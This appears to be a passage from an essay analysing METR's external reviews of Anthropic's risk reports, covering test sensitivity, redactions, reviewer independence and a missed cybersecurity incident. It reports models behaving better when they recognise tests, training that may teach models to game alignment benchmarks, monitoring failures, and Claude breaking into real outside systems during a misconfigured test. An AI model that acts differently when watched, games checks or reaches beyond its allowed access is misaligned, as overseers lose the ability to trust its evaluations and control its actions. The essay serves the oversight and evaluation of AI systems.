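Anthropic did not pay for the review. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. This removes the fee that tempted auditors in Gujarat, but METR still needs the company's permission to see anything private.

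Even an unused veto affects how much readers can learn from published reviews. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews would be damning, and companies block half of those. Readers would see 90 reviews, 10 of them damning, and would think 11% of companies had serious problems when the true figure was 20%. The October review was quite critical, so Anthropic evidently did not block all criticism.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

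METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

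The reason for a low risk rating matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a misaligned model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards fail half the time. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 40% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2%, even though the developer's safeguards and training are no worse. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities could therefore become wrong with the next model.

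In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), 97 days after the date the risk rating applied to. The section covers AI that takes over research and development, including building better AI. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in this area too, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

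### What a passed test is worth

The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of real failures it detects. A developer can run a test perfectly, report the result honestly and still learn very little if the sensitivity is low.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and that a test catches half of the unsafe ones and never fails a safe one. It passes 900 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones. A system that has passed therefore still has a chance of 50/950, or about 5%, of being unsafe, compared with 10% before the test. In general, if a share *u* of systems is unsafe and the test catches a share *d* of those, the chance that a system is unsafe after a pass is

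*u*(1 − *d*) / (*u*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *u*).

| Unsafe systems the test catches | Chance of being unsafe after a pass, if 10% are unsafe | The same, if 30% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A failed test would be much more informative here. With no false alarms, a single failure proves that the system is unsafe.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was already about sensitivity. METR was concerned that a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Suppose half of all unsafe models notice the test and behave well, and the test catches 90% of the others. Its sensitivity is then 45%, and a pass reduces the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 5.8%. If Anthropic added enough similar tests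 to catch every unsafe model that didn't notice, the chance would fall only to 5.3%. To reduce it further, Anthropic would need a test that models can't recognise or other evidence, such as records of real use.

Training can weaken a test too. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

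A developer can estimate a test's sensitivity by deliberately creating failures and counting how many the test detects. Anthropic's case draws partly on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. This evidence is limited because a fault that researchers know how to create may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Anthropic concludes from this evidence only that severe, unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

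### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real check that can miss incidents. In July, the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Claude had been told in an outside firm's test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left it online.

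The AI agent that carried out the search had overlooked a set of records. Anthropic's staff found these records in August while assembling material for METR, and the records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

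That is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to establish that the wider search was sensitive. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same firm, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would detect other kinds of incidents.

METR contributed to this discovery before it had analysed the missing records. A company that has to hand over its files has a reason to check them first, so outside review may help even when the reviewer finds nothing.

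### Figures, judgement and private documents

Indicators could answer only part of each question in the misalignment case.

| Question | What indicators can record | What needs judgement or private documents |
|---|---|---|
| Could the models cause a catastrophe? | Scores on tests of ability | Whether a model hides abilities, and what score would be dangerous |
| Do they have harmful aims? | Behaviour in alignment tests | Whether the models recognised the tests or had learned to pass them |
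| Would Anthropic notice harmful behaviour? | Results from tests of its monitoring | How serious the misses were, including examples left out of the public report |
| Has Anthropic considered the right dangers? | Almost nothing | Whether the list of threats is complete |

Someone also has to judge whether the combined evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic supports its third step with experience of earlier models, the adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It says two of these make severe, unnoticed misalignment unlikely and two make it only somewhat unlikely, yet it concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely. Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For instance, if models recognise when they are being tested, both the current results and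 the good record of earlier models could be misleading.

For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But the redactions also made the company look safer to the public than to people who had read everything, and the public could not have found that out without METR.

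In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes producing new facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing evidence that a company has collected. Buck also considers whether a conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. Buck classifies METR's earlier review of the sabotage report as an analysis of the company's evidence that drew on private facts. The October review did the same. Readers who can't see those facts have to trust METR's reading of them, and METR has to trust that Anthropic recorded them correctly.

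Buck also says that reviewers face a dilemma when evidence is missing. If they give their best guess, a company that is doing worse than people expect gains by keeping quiet. If they give low marks for secrecy, the marks no longer reflect the real risk, and insiders may dismiss them. This happened to AI Lab Watch, a website that rated Google's security poorly because the company had disclosed little about it. METR avoided part of the problem by giving two answers, one about the likely risk and one about the quality of the case. A principal that wants to encourage disclosure could base its penalties on the second.

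### Anthropic's response and the November review

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the October review in public, but it announced new terms for outside evaluators shortly before the review came out. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that six METR employees will get nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, except to user data, legal information and details of how the models are built. Anthropic gives up the right to block METR's analysis and may ask for redactions only in categories fixed in advance. These terms address two of the October review's main limits, Anthropic's veto and the reliance on a single document.

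METR had closer access for its November work, which Anthropic had arranged separately. It had about 11 weeks with internal data and also interviewed staff. With this access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain the estimate.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic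 also benefits from the secrecy.

The brief October review thus appeared without redactions, while the much deeper November review lost important details. In November, METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

### Could METR have found against Anthropic?

In the September essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

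The point about authority is hard to answer. Even if Anthropic promises not to veto a review, it can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The point about closeness is weaker as a prediction of what METR will write, since METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It found that Anthropic had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

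METR has therefore shown that it can find errors and is willing to publish them. It is much harder to tell whether METR would recognise a dangerous model, because it agreed in the May, October and November reviews that the risk was low or very low. Those verdicts may well have been right, but a reviewer who always agreed would have reached them too.

A developer could test this without waiting for a disaster by planting serious flaws in a mock risk report and giving it to reviewers who don't know where the flaws are. If the reviewers found eight of ten flaws, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The trial would therefore need many more flaws, or several teams, to show how much a favourable review should lower estimates of the risk.
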